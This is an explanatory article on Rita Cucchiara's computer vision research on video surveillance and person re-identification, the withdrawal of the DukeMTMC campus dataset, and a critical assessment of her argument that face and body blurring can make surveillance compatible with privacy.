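# Rita Cucchiara on surveillance, biometrics and ethics in computer vision

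## Her research on people in video, and how much identity each task uses

Rita Cucchiara is an Italian computer scientist and the rector of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia (Unimore). Her field is computer vision, the part of AI that gets information out of images. For more than thirty years she has worked mainly on software that finds people in video, follows them and interprets what they do. She has run the laboratory AImageLab since 2000, and it now has more than 60 researchers, teachers and students, according to her Unimore CV. Her term as rector runs from 2025 to 2031 (Unimore, 2025). She is the first woman to hold the post in 850 years, according to the university's magazine, Focus Unimore (2025). She also belonged to the nine-person working group behind Governo Italiano's *Programma strategico Intelligenza Artificiale 2022-2024* (2021), and she was one of the fourteen experts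 who wrote the national AI strategy for 2024-2026, according to *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l’Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024), a press release from Italy's digital agency, AgID. In May 2026 the prime minister's office appointed thirteen people to update that strategy, and she is not among them (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026).

Cucchiara, Baraldi and colleagues (2024), in *Video Surveillance and Privacy*, argued that surveillance can make people safer without identifying them. How far that holds depends on what the system computes, because "video surveillance" covers several tasks, some of which come much closer to identifying people than others. For example, a woman in a red coat might walk past camera A at a station entrance and, four minutes later, past camera B on a platform.

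| Task | What the software works out | What it stores | Does it need a face or a name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background suppression | Which pixels differ from the empty scene | An image of the empty scene, and her outline | Neither |
| Person detection | Where in the image there is a human being | A rectangle around her | Neither |
| Tracking | Which rectangle in the next frame, or in an overlapping camera, is hers | A path with a temporary number | Neither |
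| Person re-identification | Which images from other cameras or times resemble her | A list of numbers that describes her appearance | No name; a face can help |
| Action recognition and anomaly detection | What she is doing, or whether it is unusual | A label or a score, with a time | Neither |
| Scene description | A sentence about the image | Text | Neither, though a name can slip into the text |
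| Facial recognition | How closely her face matches stored faces | Numerical descriptions of faces, often with names | A face, and a name if the aim is to learn who she is |

### From moving pixels to a path

Cucchiara's early work dealt with the first row. In 2003 her group published Sakbot, a method for fixed cameras, which Cucchiara, Grana and colleagues, in *Detecting Moving Objects, Ghosts and Shadows in Video Streams*, described step by step. For every pixel the program keeps an estimate of the scene with nobody in it. It samples recent frames, typically one in ten, adds its own previous estimate with some weight, and takes the median colour. The woman covers any given patch of floor for only a few of those samples, so her coat barely affects the median. The program then compares each pixel $p$ of the new frame $I$ with the background estimate $B$ and keeps the largest difference in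 any colour channel:

$$D(p) = \max_{c \in \{R,G,B\}} |I_c(p) - B_c(p)|$$

Suppose a floor pixel normally has the red, green and blue values (120, 118, 110), and the coat changes them to (190, 30, 40). The differences are 70, 88 and 70, so $D$ is 88. If that exceeds the threshold, the pixel counts as foreground.

Most of the difficulty lies in handling errors. A person's shadow also changes the floor, but it darkens it without altering its hue or saturation much, and the program uses that to separate her shadow from her body. A car that has stood still long enough to become part of the background leaves a "ghost" when it drives off, a patch that looks like an object only because the background estimate is out of date. Sakbot measures the motion inside each patch and discards the patches that aren't moving. What remains is a silhouette, and because nothing in the method is specific to people,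 it would extract a dog's just as well.

Person detection determines whether the shape is human. Researchers came to treat this as a classification problem, in which a program labels many rectangular windows of the image as person or no person. The early detectors relied on features that engineers designed by hand, such as the directions of edges within the window. In 2011, Cucchiara, Giovanni Gualdi and Andrea Prati presented a program that avoided an exhaustive search by sampling windows in stages. Neural networks that learn their own features have since taken over, and according to the 2024 article by Cucchiara and colleagues, they find people very precisely even in large, crowded scenes.

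Tracking then joins the rectangles into a path. Within one camera this is fairly easy, since a person moves only a little between frames. With several cameras, the software has to give the same person the same number in each view. Calderara, Cucchiara and Prati showed in *Bayesian-Competitive Consistent Labeling for People Surveillance* (2008) that geometry alone can do this where the views overlap. During set-up, one person walks around the area while the software records where their feet touch the ground in each image. From these points it calculates a matrix that converts the position of any spot on the ground in camera A's image to its position in camera B's.

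When the woman later appears in A, the program takes the line from her feet to her head, works out where that line would fall in B, and counts how many of its pixels land inside each silhouette there. It repeats the test from B to A. It also checks whether a silhouette might be a group, and gives more weight in advance to groups whose members stand close together and apart from everyone else. Then it picks the most probable assignment. Calderara and colleagues reported 100 percent accuracy for a single person with a clean silhouette, and 96 to 100 percent with groups and faulty silhouettes. They left out colour because it shifts from camera to camera, and the method doesn't use faces either.

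### Re-identification: the same person, without a name

At the station, though, the two cameras' views do not overlap. The woman leaves one view and enters the other four minutes later, so the system cannot use geometry to match her. It has to use re-identification, the last stage of a process that the survey *Person Re-identification* (2016) divides into detection, tracking and retrieval.

In an earlier survey, *People Re-identification in Surveillance and Forensics*, Vezzani, Baltieri and Cucchiara (2013) explained re-identification by what stays constant. From one frame to the next, a person's position, the camera's viewpoint, the clothes and the body all stay nearly the same, and tracking can use all four. Re-identification has to match people after a gap in time and a change of camera, when it can rely only on the clothes and the body. Biometric recognition, which uses the face, iris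 or fingerprint, needs only the body to stay the same, so it still works after a change of clothes.

The software begins by turning each image of a person into a "signature", or feature vector: a fixed-length list of numbers. One simple method in the survey cuts the silhouette into ten horizontal stripes and stores the average colour of each. With three colour values per stripe, that makes thirty numbers. Other methods add texture, body proportions or, where the picture is sharp enough, gait and facial features. To compare a query image $q$ with a stored image $g$, the program computes a distance between their vectors, for instance the ordinary Euclidean one:

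$$d(q,g) = \sqrt{\sum_i (q_i - g_i)^2}$$

If the vector had only two numbers, the redness of the upper body and the brightness of the legs, the woman at camera A might score (0.9, 0.2). Camera B has stored three people, with scores of (0.8, 0.3), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The distances between their vectors and hers are about 0.14, 0.30 and 1.06. The program returns them in that order, and the first is probably her, though a stranger in a similar coat could easily rank first instead.

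Researchers score such systems by how often the right person appears among the top results. On ViPER, a standard test with paired images of 632 pedestrians, the best automatic method in the 2013 survey ranked the right person first 20 percent of the time. The best score for placing the right person in the top twenty was 73 percent. Vezzani and colleagues also considered the approach useless after several days, because people change their clothes. These findings show how hard the problem was, but they predate the switch to learned features and are a poor guide to what systems can do now.

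The procedure doesn't use names. The station's computer might hold a record for "person 4107" listing camera A at 8:02, camera B at 8:06 and the north exit at 8:31. This is less than an identity, but much more than a rectangle in one frame, because it connects places and times. One named image is enough to name the whole record. If the woman taps a personal travel pass under one of the cameras, or a guard knows her, or someone runs a single sharp frame through facial recognition, her name attaches to every sighting, including those from before anyone had a reason to look. A system that stops at detection has no trail for the name to attach to. The important line in this research is therefore between tasks that treat each appearance separately and tasks that link appearances together, and it comes well before any name is involved. The EU's AI Act instead draws its line around "remote biometric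 identification", which means identifying people at a distance by comparing bodily features with a database.

Vezzani and colleagues placed re-identification between recognising a specific, already known person and establishing a unique identity. They listed uses such as searching for a suspect in video from the neighbourhood of a crime and running a visual query in an employer database. Much of the work took place within THIS, a project that Cucchiara coordinated under a European Commission programme on terrorism and other security risks. Researchers also need footage of real people for testing. Her group's 3DPeS dataset contains sequences of 200 people recorded by eight surveillance cameras on the Modena campus over several days. She also co-authored the larger DukeMTMC dataset, which went offline in 2019.

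### Behaviour, and scenes in words

A security guard usually cares more about whether someone has fallen on the tracks than about who is on the platform. Much of the later work in Modena is likewise about what people are doing. Action recognition gives a clip a label from a fixed list, such as "walking" or "archery". Trajectory analysis compares the shapes of people's paths, wherever they occur in the scene, to pick out unusual routes. For anomaly detection, AImageLab's *Research on Videosurveillance and HBU* lists a project with 31 hours of video from 58 bus rides in 2020, with up to five cameras on board and eleven realistic anomalies to find. A system that detects such events can send an alarm with a time and a place without storing anything about who was there.

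Leaving out people's names seems to give them little protection in some of the other projects on that list. One classifies people on security cameras by age, sex and what they carry. Another recorded 32 students in conversation with white and black collaborators and looked for nonverbal behaviour that correlates with the students' scores on questionnaires about implicit prejudice. Neither project needs anyone's name, but plenty of people would rather have a camera identify them than estimate their prejudices. A privacy test that covers only identification will miss that concern.

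The most recent task is description. A network extracts visual features from an image and generates a sentence word by word, such as "a woman in a red coat is waiting on a platform". This sentence includes about as much as a passer-by would notice. However, large pre-trained models learn from data that their users cannot inspect, and may have learned to recognise particular people. In the 2024 article, Cucchiara and colleagues raised this possibility and suggested teaching models to leave out proper names and other identifying details.

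### FreeSURF, and what hiding a face achieves

Privacy was a stated aim of this research well before the deep learning years. In the mid-2000s the group worked on LAICA, a project for public parks. In *Ambient Intelligence for Security in Public Parks*, Cucchiara, Prati and Vezzani wanted citizens to be able to watch a park live on the web without a breach of privacy law, and public officers to get automatic warnings of danger. The group's solution for the public images was to detect and obscure faces.

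FreeSURF, a project funded by Italy's research ministry in 2006 with several universities taking part, carried the idea further. It promised a new generation of surveillance systems "free from the control by human operators, and completely respectful of the privacy". The reasoning was that people are troubled by the person watching through a camera, and wouldn't mind one that only raises alarms, as a smoke detector does. Software would therefore do the watching and cover the faces in any footage a human saw. The pipeline analysed motion, detected and tracked people, and then located each face in order to hide it, which does not require knowing whose face it is.

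FreeSURF would have hidden the face of the woman in the red coat but still recorded her path. The data it was meant to extract included trajectories, posture and "soft" biometric traits, which are physical characteristics that narrow down who someone is without conclusively identifying them. It was also meant to annotate video so that investigators could search it later, and its steerable cameras could supply closer detail when needed.

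Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as Cucchiara and colleagues quote it, distinguishes two ways of changing personal data. Anonymisation makes the person no longer identifiable. Pseudonymisation prevents anyone from attributing the data to a specific person without additional information, which has to be kept separately.

Encrypting a video is clearly a form of pseudonymisation, because the frames are unreadable without the key and fully recoverable with it. Cucchiara and colleagues classify it that way, along with pixel scrambling. The record of person 4107 is also pseudonymised if the station keeps a separate list that links such numbers to travel passes.

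If the operator blurs the woman's face and deletes the original, a stranger who watches the clip will probably not learn who she is. But her coat, her walk, the time and the platform remain, and a colleague who saw her that morning could name her. Re-identification software would lose little information, since it takes most of its signature from the clothes. Whether the clip is anonymous under the GDPR therefore also depends on what remains visible and what other information is available. The 2024 article uses the terms inconsistently, calling the covering of faces "anonymization" in one place and listing pixelation under "pseudo-anonymization" in another. It also says that an operator might save the raw footage for authorised personnel before any blurring. That original would then be the additional information in the GDPR's definition of pseudonymisation, and the blurred copy would count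 as pseudonymised at best, however thorough the blur.

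## The DukeMTMC dataset: filmed students, worldwide use and withdrawal

DukeMTMC is a collection of surveillance video from the campus of Duke University in North Carolina. MTMC stands for multi-target, multi-camera tracking, which means following many people at once through a network of cameras. Ergys Ristani, Roger Zou and Carlo Tomasi of Duke created the dataset with Francesco Solera and Rita Cucchiara of Modena. The people in it are identified by number rather than by name. From 2016 to 2019, anyone could download the footage from a public website.

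### Eighty-five minutes on campus

Ristani, Solera and colleagues presented the footage, a new way of scoring trackers and their own tracker in *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking* (2016). Multi-camera datasets were small at the time. The largest in the paper's comparison had 255 people, and several used scripted scenes. The Duke researchers instead filmed whoever came past. On one day in March 2014, they ran eight fixed cameras around the university chapel for 85 minutes each, between lectures, when the paths were busiest. The US National Science Foundation and the US Army Research Office funded the work.

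The footage contained more than 2 million high-definition frames. Five people then spent a year marking where each passer-by's feet touched the ground and deciding which paths in different cameras belonged to the same person. They marked nearly 100,000 points by hand, and software filled in the frames between. The paper reports 2,834 people, more than in all the earlier datasets combined, though the abstract gives the figure as "more than 2,700". In *Duke MTMC Dataset*, the researcher Adam Harvey (2021) found 1,812 in the annotation file and used 2,000 as an approximation.

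Only two pairs of cameras had overlapping views, and the overlaps were small, so the geometric matching that Cucchiara had published in 2008 was of little use. Up to 50 people at a time were in the blind spots, some for a while. Another 891 people walked past only one camera, so any software that matched them to someone on another camera was wrong. The team's own tracker joined detections into short fragments, fragments into paths within one camera, and paths into identities across cameras. For the last step, it compared the colours of the body, stripe by stripe, rather than faces, and checked whether the timing was plausible.

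### What the identity score rewards

The new score, IDF1, measures how much of the time a tracker gives each person the right ID number. The evaluator first pairs each real person with at most one of the tracker's numbers, choosing the pairs that leave the fewest wrong frames overall. IDTP counts the frames in which a person carries the paired number. IDFN counts the frames in which a person should carry it but doesn't, and IDFP counts the frames in which the tracker puts a number where it doesn't belong.

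$$IDF_1 = \frac{2\,IDTP}{2\,IDTP + IDFP + IDFN}$$

Suppose a student is visible for 100 frames, and the tracker labels her 12 for 60 frames and 31 for the other 40. The evaluator matches her with 12, so IDTP is 60. The remaining 40 frames count as errors twice, once because she lacks her correct label and once because 31 matches no real student. The score is 120 / (120 + 40 + 40), or 0.6.

An older measure, MOTA, would have given this tracker 0.99. It starts from 1 and subtracts missed detections, false detections and changes of number, each as a share of the true detections, and this tracker made only one change in 100 frames. Ristani and colleagues used an example to explain why they wanted a different measure. Two trackers follow a suspect through an airport. One changes his number once, at the security checkpoint, and never recovers, so it is right for 67 percent of his route. The other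 switches back and forth seven times but is right for 83 percent. Over 100 frames, the first tracker scores higher on MOTA, by 0.99 to 0.93, and the second scores higher on IDF1, by 0.83 to 0.67. The researchers argued that airport security would probably prefer the second tracker, because it gives the suspect's position for longer and leads to his arrest at the gate.

They presented IDF1 as a measure for users in "sports, security, or surveillance", who need identities to persist, and measures like MOTA as better for helping engineers find where errors come from.

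That choice matters for privacy because raising IDF1 makes it easier to reconstruct people's routes, with or without their names. Suppose a system detects the student perfectly but gives her a new ID number at each of four cameras, for 25 frames apiece. Nobody could work out her route from the ID numbers alone, and the system's IDF1 would be 50 / (50 + 75 + 75), or 0.25.

### Who used the footage

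Other researchers took it up quickly. Murgia's Financial Times investigation, *Who's using your face?* (2019), reported citations from 96 institutions. Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace, who ran the Megapixels project on such datasets, checked which papers had actually used the data and where their authors worked. Duke's student newspaper, The Chronicle, published their totals in *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019). China had 143 verified citations, 47.8 percent of the world total, and the United States was second with 57.

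The Chinese users included the companies CloudWalk, Hikvision, Megvii, SenseNets and SenseTime. Several of them had supplied Chinese police with facial recognition software, at a time when the government was using such technology to monitor the Uyghur minority. Two military academies, the National University of Defense Technology and the Army Engineering University of the People's Liberation Army, had also tested software on the data. In 2018, researchers from SenseNets and SenseTime used DukeMTMC for experiments on re-identification and gave suspect tracking as an application. But Harvey found similar work in the West, done or supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, the American intelligence research agency IARPA, IBM and Microsoft.

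These records of published research show that the companies tested methods on the students' images, but not that any police system contains something learned from them. The licence prohibited commercial use, and Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, found no clear evidence that anyone had broken that rule. The rule did not cover use by governments, though, which can be at least as worrying. Michael Schoenfeld, a Duke vice president, told The Chronicle that the university had "no way of knowing" what people had done with their copies.

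As Harvey pointed out, the papers helped speed up progress in multi-camera tracking, as the dataset's creators had hoped, so it would also be wrong to call most of this misuse. Harvey also cited a 2017 follow-up by the creators on tracking social groups across cameras, which named surveillance and security among its applications.

Researchers also built new datasets from DukeMTMC, and Peng and colleagues identified seven. The most popular by far is DukeMTMC-reID, which has 36,411 cropped images of 1,404 people and is used to test re-identification. Its makers could reuse the existing rectangles and labels, so producing it took little work compared with the year of annotation behind the original. Gou, Karanam and colleagues made another re-identification set in *DukeMTMC4ReID* (2017), which led to work on facial recognition.

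### The withdrawal, and the faces

Murgia's article first appeared on 19 April 2019, and the dataset's website went offline on 25 April. According to Schoenfeld, media reports had prompted an investigation by Duke's Institutional Review Board, the committee that reviews research on human subjects. The board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and a dataset that researchers could obtain only on request, but the team had filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Schoenfeld called this a "significant deviation" from the protocol.

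Duke objected to the study because it departed from what the board had approved, not because it used outdoor cameras. In The Chronicle's *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019), Schoenfeld described the outdoor campus as public space, where a security camera or someone's Instagram post can capture anybody. Still, the board's two conditions would have prevented much of what followed. An indoor study would probably have recorded fewer passers-by, and if access had been on request, somebody at Duke would at least have known who had the footage.

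Before the withdrawal, Ristani had told Murgia that a review board had approved the work, that posters around the area announced the filming, and that no student had asked to be left out. In *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the student newspaper, The Chronicle, Tomasi wrote that the posters stood at every entrance to the recording area, described the research, and gave an email address and phone number for anyone who wanted their data erased. He said he had believed he was following the board's guidelines but had failed to consult it "at critical junctures". He took full responsibility and apologised to the people in the videos and to Duke.

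The absence of objections is weak evidence of consent. Murgia could not tell from the footage whether students had noticed the posters, and The Chronicle could not get a picture of one. Tomasi did not mention consent forms. A student who did read the poster would have learned about a research project, but could hardly have guessed that a Chinese military academy would use the recording. When former students and a library employee asked The Chronicle how to find out whether they were in the dataset, the newspaper could not tell them, because the researchers had never needed a list of names. By then, deleting the data at Duke would not have removed the copies elsewhere. The cameras also covered the entrances to the Divinity School and the space in front of the chapel, and Harvey noted that they had recorded students on their way into a place of worship.

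Tomasi also made a correction in his letter: "I have never worked on facial recognition." The newspaper had reported that researchers used the footage to improve facial recognition, but most of them were working on re-identifying people by their whole bodies. The 2016 paper does not contradict him, since it deals with tracking and its software would work equally well on people with their backs to the camera.

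But the statement covers only his own research, and the students also had reason to worry about what other researchers did with the data. A year before the letter, *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (Cheng, Zhu and Gong, 2018) had introduced QMUL-SurvFace, a set of 463,507 faces for testing facial recognition on poor surveillance images. Cheng, Zhu and Gong ran a face detector over 17 re-identification datasets and removed the false detections by hand. One of the datasets was DukeMTMC4ReID, which contained 1,852 people. The detector found usable faces for 1,690 of them, or 91 percent, in 17,575 images. Training or testing facial recognition requires knowing which faces belong to the same person. The existing person labels supplied that information, so Duke's tracking annotations became labels for faces.

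The immediate danger was modest. Faces in QMUL-SurvFace average 24 by 20 pixels, and the program CentreFace ranked the right person first in only 29.9 percent of searches, even when that person was certain to be among the candidates. But those results are from 2018, and the images remain available for better software. Tomasi also wrote that his group was "uninterested in determining personal identity from images". That fits the paper if he meant names, but it fits less well with a score designed to reward keeping the same number on a suspect all the way to the gate.

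### Use after 2019

Taking down the website had little effect on research. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an early count by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, found 135 later papers that used the data, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. For their 2021 study, they examined a 20 percent sample of the papers that cited DukeMTMC or its offshoots. In the sampled papers from 2020 alone, they found 73 uses, which implies hundreds in total. All but one were through a derived dataset, and 63 involved DukeMTMC-reID. They could not find the original dataset online, but DukeMTMC-reID and a video version were still available to download.

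Peng and colleagues allowed that some of the papers from 2020 may have been under way before the withdrawal, but they also blamed the way the dataset was withdrawn. The website simply disappeared. The apology appeared in a student newspaper, where computer scientists in other countries were unlikely to see it, and it did not ask anyone to stop using the data. Three people on Reddit asked where they could still get a copy. Duke's case is not unusual. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that the field has no standard procedure for retiring a dataset and that creators often withdraw one without an explanation.

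New papers were still using the images in 2026, too late for work already in progress in 2019 to be the reason. In January, *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) included DukeMTMC-reID among nine test sets. In February, *From Calibration to Refinement* (2026) noted that the set "is not public" but still reported results on it. In May, *DPM++* (2026) reported a record on it, with the program ranking the right person first 91.4 percent of the time. That is far above the 20 percent in the 2013 survey. Although the tests differ, re-identification has plainly become much more capable, and the Duke students' images have helped researchers measure that progress. The set appears again in September, in *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (2026), and in November, in *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2026).

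A handful of papers can't show whether such use is growing or shrinking, but some of it is by researchers who know about the withdrawal. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) states that Duke retracted the dataset and that some researchers still use it, then compares methods by their results on it. To compare a new method with older ones, researchers need its score on the same established benchmark, and each paper that reports a score gives the next team a reason to do the same.

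### Cucchiara's part

Cucchiara, one of the Modena researchers, was fourth of the five authors on the 2016 paper, which does not specify what each author did. Duke's findings concern a study protocol at Duke, and Tomasi accepted responsibility for breaching it. There is no evidence that Cucchiara knew what the board had approved, or that she took part in the decision to film outdoors or to publish without restrictions. She did co-author the paper, which announced that the footage was publicly available and recommended its own score for surveillance.

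Cucchiara has made no known public comment on the withdrawal. The 2024 article in which she and her colleagues argued for surveillance without identification does not mention DukeMTMC, although few cases are as directly relevant.

QMUL-SurvFace also contains faces from two of Cucchiara's own laboratory's datasets. It took 366 faces of 133 people from 3DPeS, the Modena campus recordings that Baltieri, Vezzani and Cucchiara (2011), in *3DPes*, had offered for research on surveillance and forensics. Another 107 faces come from SARC3D, a smaller Modena dataset. Cucchiara was not an author of QMUL-SurvFace, and it is unclear whether anyone asked her group beforehand. Both of her laboratory's datasets were meant for recognising people by their bodies, and were reused for face recognition without any new filming.

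Peng and colleagues proposed separating blame from responsibility, because someone who did not cause a harm may still be well placed to reduce it. They wanted dataset creators to make a retraction explicit wherever copies survive, and conference committees to require authors to check whether their data has been retracted. On that view, although Tomasi accepted the blame, any of the five co-authors could still publicly ask researchers to stop using the images. Cucchiara has had more influence than most, as a general chair of two leading computer vision conferences, ECCV in 2022 and CVPR in 2024, according to her Unimore CV. General chairs usually leave the choice of papers to others, so these posts do not make her answerable for any particular paper, but she was well placed to propose a check for retracted data.

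## Her case for surveillance without identification, and the experiments behind it

In 2024, five years after the DukeMTMC website went offline, Cucchiara and colleagues published a general defence of video surveillance in *Computer*, an IEEE magazine. Most people, they wrote, think that surveillance and privacy are incompatible. They argued that AI can reconcile the two, in four steps:

1. Privacy concerns whether someone can recognise an individual and use that person's data.
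2. A system can understand what people are doing without information about their identity, face or appearance.
3. Software can now do the watching, so nobody needs to monitor the screens continuously.
4. An alarm may create a need to identify someone. Without an alarm, everyone's identity must stay private.

A camera that never identifies anyone cannot violate privacy if privacy is only about identity. But the article also quotes the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà, who called privacy a subjective concept that varies with people, times and places. His view is hard to reconcile with such a narrow definition.

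Cucchiara and colleagues also complained that the public debate had "created prejudicial vetoes on technological achievements and biased public opinion". They said researchers now avoid even the term "video surveillance". But they credited the debate with encouraging good privacy practices, and they accepted that surveillance had served to suppress democratic expression, mentioning the Hong Kong protests of 2019. That concession weakens the charge of prejudice, because people who have seen such systems used against protesters have a reason to want a veto.

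In the article, Cucchiara and colleagues assume that surveillance makes people safer. They mention that video summaries were used after the Boston Marathon bombing, but also that a London police chief called the city's cameras an "utter fiasco". They blame the poor images and weak software of the time. They may be right, but they give no figures on crimes prevented or solved.

### Recognising actions in blurred video

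Researchers can test whether software can recognise an action without seeing who performs it. *Estimating (and Fixing) the Effect of Face Obfuscation in Video Recognition* (Tomei, Baraldi and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper that Cucchiara co-authored, does this for blurred faces. Tomei's doctoral thesis, *Deep video understanding for human actions, multimedia and computing*, gives the fullest account and also covers blurred bodies.

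The group used Kinetics-400, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips, each with one of 400 labels, such as "archery" or "yawning". It has about 240,000 clips for training and almost 20,000 for testing. One program located the faces in every frame and another traced the outlines of whole bodies. The group then blurred either the faces or the bodies by replacing each pixel with the average of its neighbours. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of test clips for which the network's first guess is right.

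A network trained on clear video scored 69.2 on clear clips, 67.2 with blurred faces and 56.5 with blurred bodies. Blurring faces lowered scores most for actions that involve the face, such as whistling and playing the harmonica. Part of the loss arose because the network had never been trained on blurred people. When the group trained it on blurred clips instead, it scored 68.6 with blurred faces and 65.7 with blurred bodies.

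To recover more, the group used knowledge distillation. A "teacher" network learns from the clear clips. A "student" of the same design receives only the blurred versions, and has to produce both the correct label and the teacher's probabilities for all 400 labels. Training minimises this sum:

$$L = \ell(f_s(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(s_t \parallel s_s)$$

Here $f_s(x)$ is the student's output for the blurred clip $x$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for missing the correct label $y$. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities $s_s$ are from the teacher's, $s_t$, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that difference. The program divides both networks' raw scores by 5 before the comparison, which evens out the probabilities.

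Suppose the teacher gives a clip raw scores of 5 for archery, 3 for golf and 0 for yoga. With only those three labels, the probabilities would normally be about 88, 12 and 1 percent. After the division, they are about 49, 33 and 18 percent. The student now gets a clear signal that the clip looks more like golf than yoga, which it would not get from the label "archery" alone.

| What the network sees | Top-1 without a teacher | Top-1 with a teacher |
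|---|---|---|
| Clear video | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| Blurred faces | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Blurred bodies | 65.7 | 68.5 |

Distillation helps even when nobody is blurred, so the fair comparison is with the clear-video student's 70.6, which Tomei treated as an upper bound. That figure appears in the thesis but not in the 2024 article. Compared with it, blurring faces lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and blurring bodies lowers it by 2.1, or about 400 test clips. The article instead compares every result with 69.2, which makes blurring faces seem to raise accuracy by 1.1 points and blurring bodies seem to lower it by only 0.7. Cucchiara and colleagues concluded that recognition is possible "without loss of accuracy even when faces or full bodies are obfuscated". That is nearly right for faces but too strong for bodies, for which even their table shows a loss.

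Other work supports the result for faces. In *Effect of Face Obfuscation Methods on Pose-Based Action Recognition*, Raza, Lochhead and Fisher found that modern ways of hiding faces need not make software worse at recognising actions from body posture.

It is less clear how well the result for bodies would carry over to a security camera. YouTube clips contain many clues besides the person, such as the field behind an archer. Tomei noticed that blurring bodies reduced accuracy most where the surroundings reveal little, as with tying a tie or carrying a baby. Even after distillation, accuracy on "opening bottle" was 16 points lower than on clear video. A station platform looks the same whether someone on it is waiting, fighting or falling ill, so accuracy in surveillance would probably be lower than the Kinetics averages.

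### Captions, and models that may already know people

The group ran a similar test on image captions, using photographs of people from COCO, a standard image collection. The main measure, CIDEr, scores how closely a generated caption matches captions written by people, giving distinctive phrases more weight than common ones. The score was 124.6 with clear images and 123.0 with blurred faces, which distillation raised to 124.8. With blurred bodies it was 115.2, and distillation raised it only to 116.7. Distillation therefore recovered only 16 percent of the captioning performance lost to body blurring, compared with 80 percent of the loss in action recognition.

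A likely reason is that people describe other people by their clothes, age and sex. A network can't produce "a woman in a red coat" from a smear, and its score drops if the human captions mention the coat. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing information that the blur was meant to remove.

Someone who uses a large pretrained model cannot blur the training images, because the developer has already trained it. Cucchiara and colleagues suggested teaching such models to withhold names, but they proposed this as future research and reported no experiment on it. They also conceded that there is no way to fully control the text these networks generate.

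Even if the training worked, it would change the model's sentences but not necessarily what the model can recognise. If its internal features still distinguish one person from another, an operator could use them for re-identification. A caption can also identify someone without a name. Many regular passengers could recognise the person described in "a man with a white cane and a guide dog boards the 7:42".

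### Where the training data comes from

For privacy by design, Cucchiara and colleagues wanted a network that could understand activity without using information about identity and learn without sensitive data. Distillation still requires sensitive data, because the teacher network learns from clear video of real people. They admitted that "an ultimate solution is not fully available".

Tomei anticipated part of this objection. The student receives only the teacher's final scores, and he thought recovering sensitive information from them was practically unfeasible. He added that any leak would concern the people in the training clips, not the people the finished system watches. Both points are plausible, although he did not test the first with an attack. But they address only leaks, and someone still has to collect and store the clear video. Training the student without the teacher lowers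 accuracy on blurred bodies from 68.5 to 65.7, and even then someone has to film people before blurring them.

Researchers who use synthetic data don't have to film anyone. Cucchiara helped create *MOTSynth* (2021), a dataset made with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The team placed virtual cameras around the game's city, planned 384 scenes and recorded each one by day and by night in random weather. They turned 579 game characters into 9,519 by varying their clothes, hair and bags. The software tracks every character's position, so it can label them automatically. The dataset has 1.3 million frames with 40 million labelled rectangles and took 16 hours of manual work, whereas five people had needed a year to annotate DukeMTMC.

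The paper mentions that DukeMTMC went offline "due to privacy concerns" and presents synthetic data as a possible way to avoid such problems. Cucchiara is not known to have commented more directly on the withdrawal than in this passing remark, and the paper has many authors.

The team tested the trained networks on MOT17, a set of real street videos. The main results were:

- **Detection:** Four detectors trained on the game footage all beat the same detectors trained on COCO photographs, by 1.9 to 3.7 points of average precision, a measure that rewards finding people without false detections.
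- **Re-identification:** A network trained on game characters ranked the right person first 92.8 percent of the time, against 91.9 percent for one trained on two datasets of real people.
- **Tracking:** A tracker trained only on MOTSynth had an IDF1 of 56.9, against 52.3 for the same tracker trained on real images.

The tracker did worse on MOT20, which shows extremely dense crowds. Its IDF1 there was 39.7 and rose to 52.8 only after further training on real footage. The team attributed the worse results to the lack of such crowds in their scenes.

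The training still involved some images of real people. Every network started from weights learned on ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs, and *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) points out that many people appear in those photographs incidentally. The same study found that blurring their faces hardly affects object recognition, so a blurred ImageNet might be a better starting point. Action recognition is a harder case. Cucchiara and colleagues wrote that covering the variety of things people do would take costly synthetic datasets.

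Synthetic data protects the people whose images would otherwise have been used for training, but not the people the finished system is used on. The re-identification result shows this, because a network trained on synthetic pedestrians was slightly better at recognising real ones.

### Recognising people after the blur

The Modena experiments measured how far blurring reduces accuracy, but not how much privacy it provides. Measuring privacy would require trying to re-identify the blurred people.

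Some success is plausible because averaging neighbouring pixels removes detail but keeps the overall colour. The red coat becomes a red smear, so software that compares average colours would lose little. The woman's outline also still moves with her gait. Tomei tested body blurring because he recognised that clothes and accessories can reveal identity. Dave (2022), in *SPAct*, likewise listed clothing, hairstyle and physique among the attributes that a privacy-preserving system should hide.

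Attackers can also exploit knowledge of the filter. Ruchaud and Dugelay (2016), in *Automatic face anonymization in visual data*, showed that once software has identified the type and strength of a filter, existing methods can partly cancel its effect on facial recognition. Another approach is to blur photographs of known people in the same way and compare them with the blurred face. *Evaluating Image Obfuscation under DL-Assisted Privacy Attacks* reports that the risk to blurred faces grows with the attacker's background knowledge. A station operator has plenty of this knowledge from its travel-pass records and from staff who know the regular passengers.

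Solid masks work better than blurs. According to the survey *Sanitization of Multimedia Content* (2022), masking can reduce recognition of a person to almost zero, although the shape of the body may still reveal their sex. In a Leiden student thesis from 2025-2026, Nizielski compared ways of hiding different body parts. Pixelating the head at medium strength gave the best balance between privacy and action recognition. Pixelating the whole body leaked no more private information than the best specialised neural networks, so strong protection may not need elaborate methods.

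All these filters depend on finding the person first. MIT CSAIL's *Security tool guarantees privacy in surveillance footage* warns that blurring systems can miss faces. Tomei did not track faces from one frame to the next, and reported complete anonymisation in "the vast majority" of clips. At 25 frames per second, a ten-second clip has 250 frames. A detector that misses a face in 1 percent of them leaves two or three clear pictures, and one may be enough to identify the person throughout the clip.

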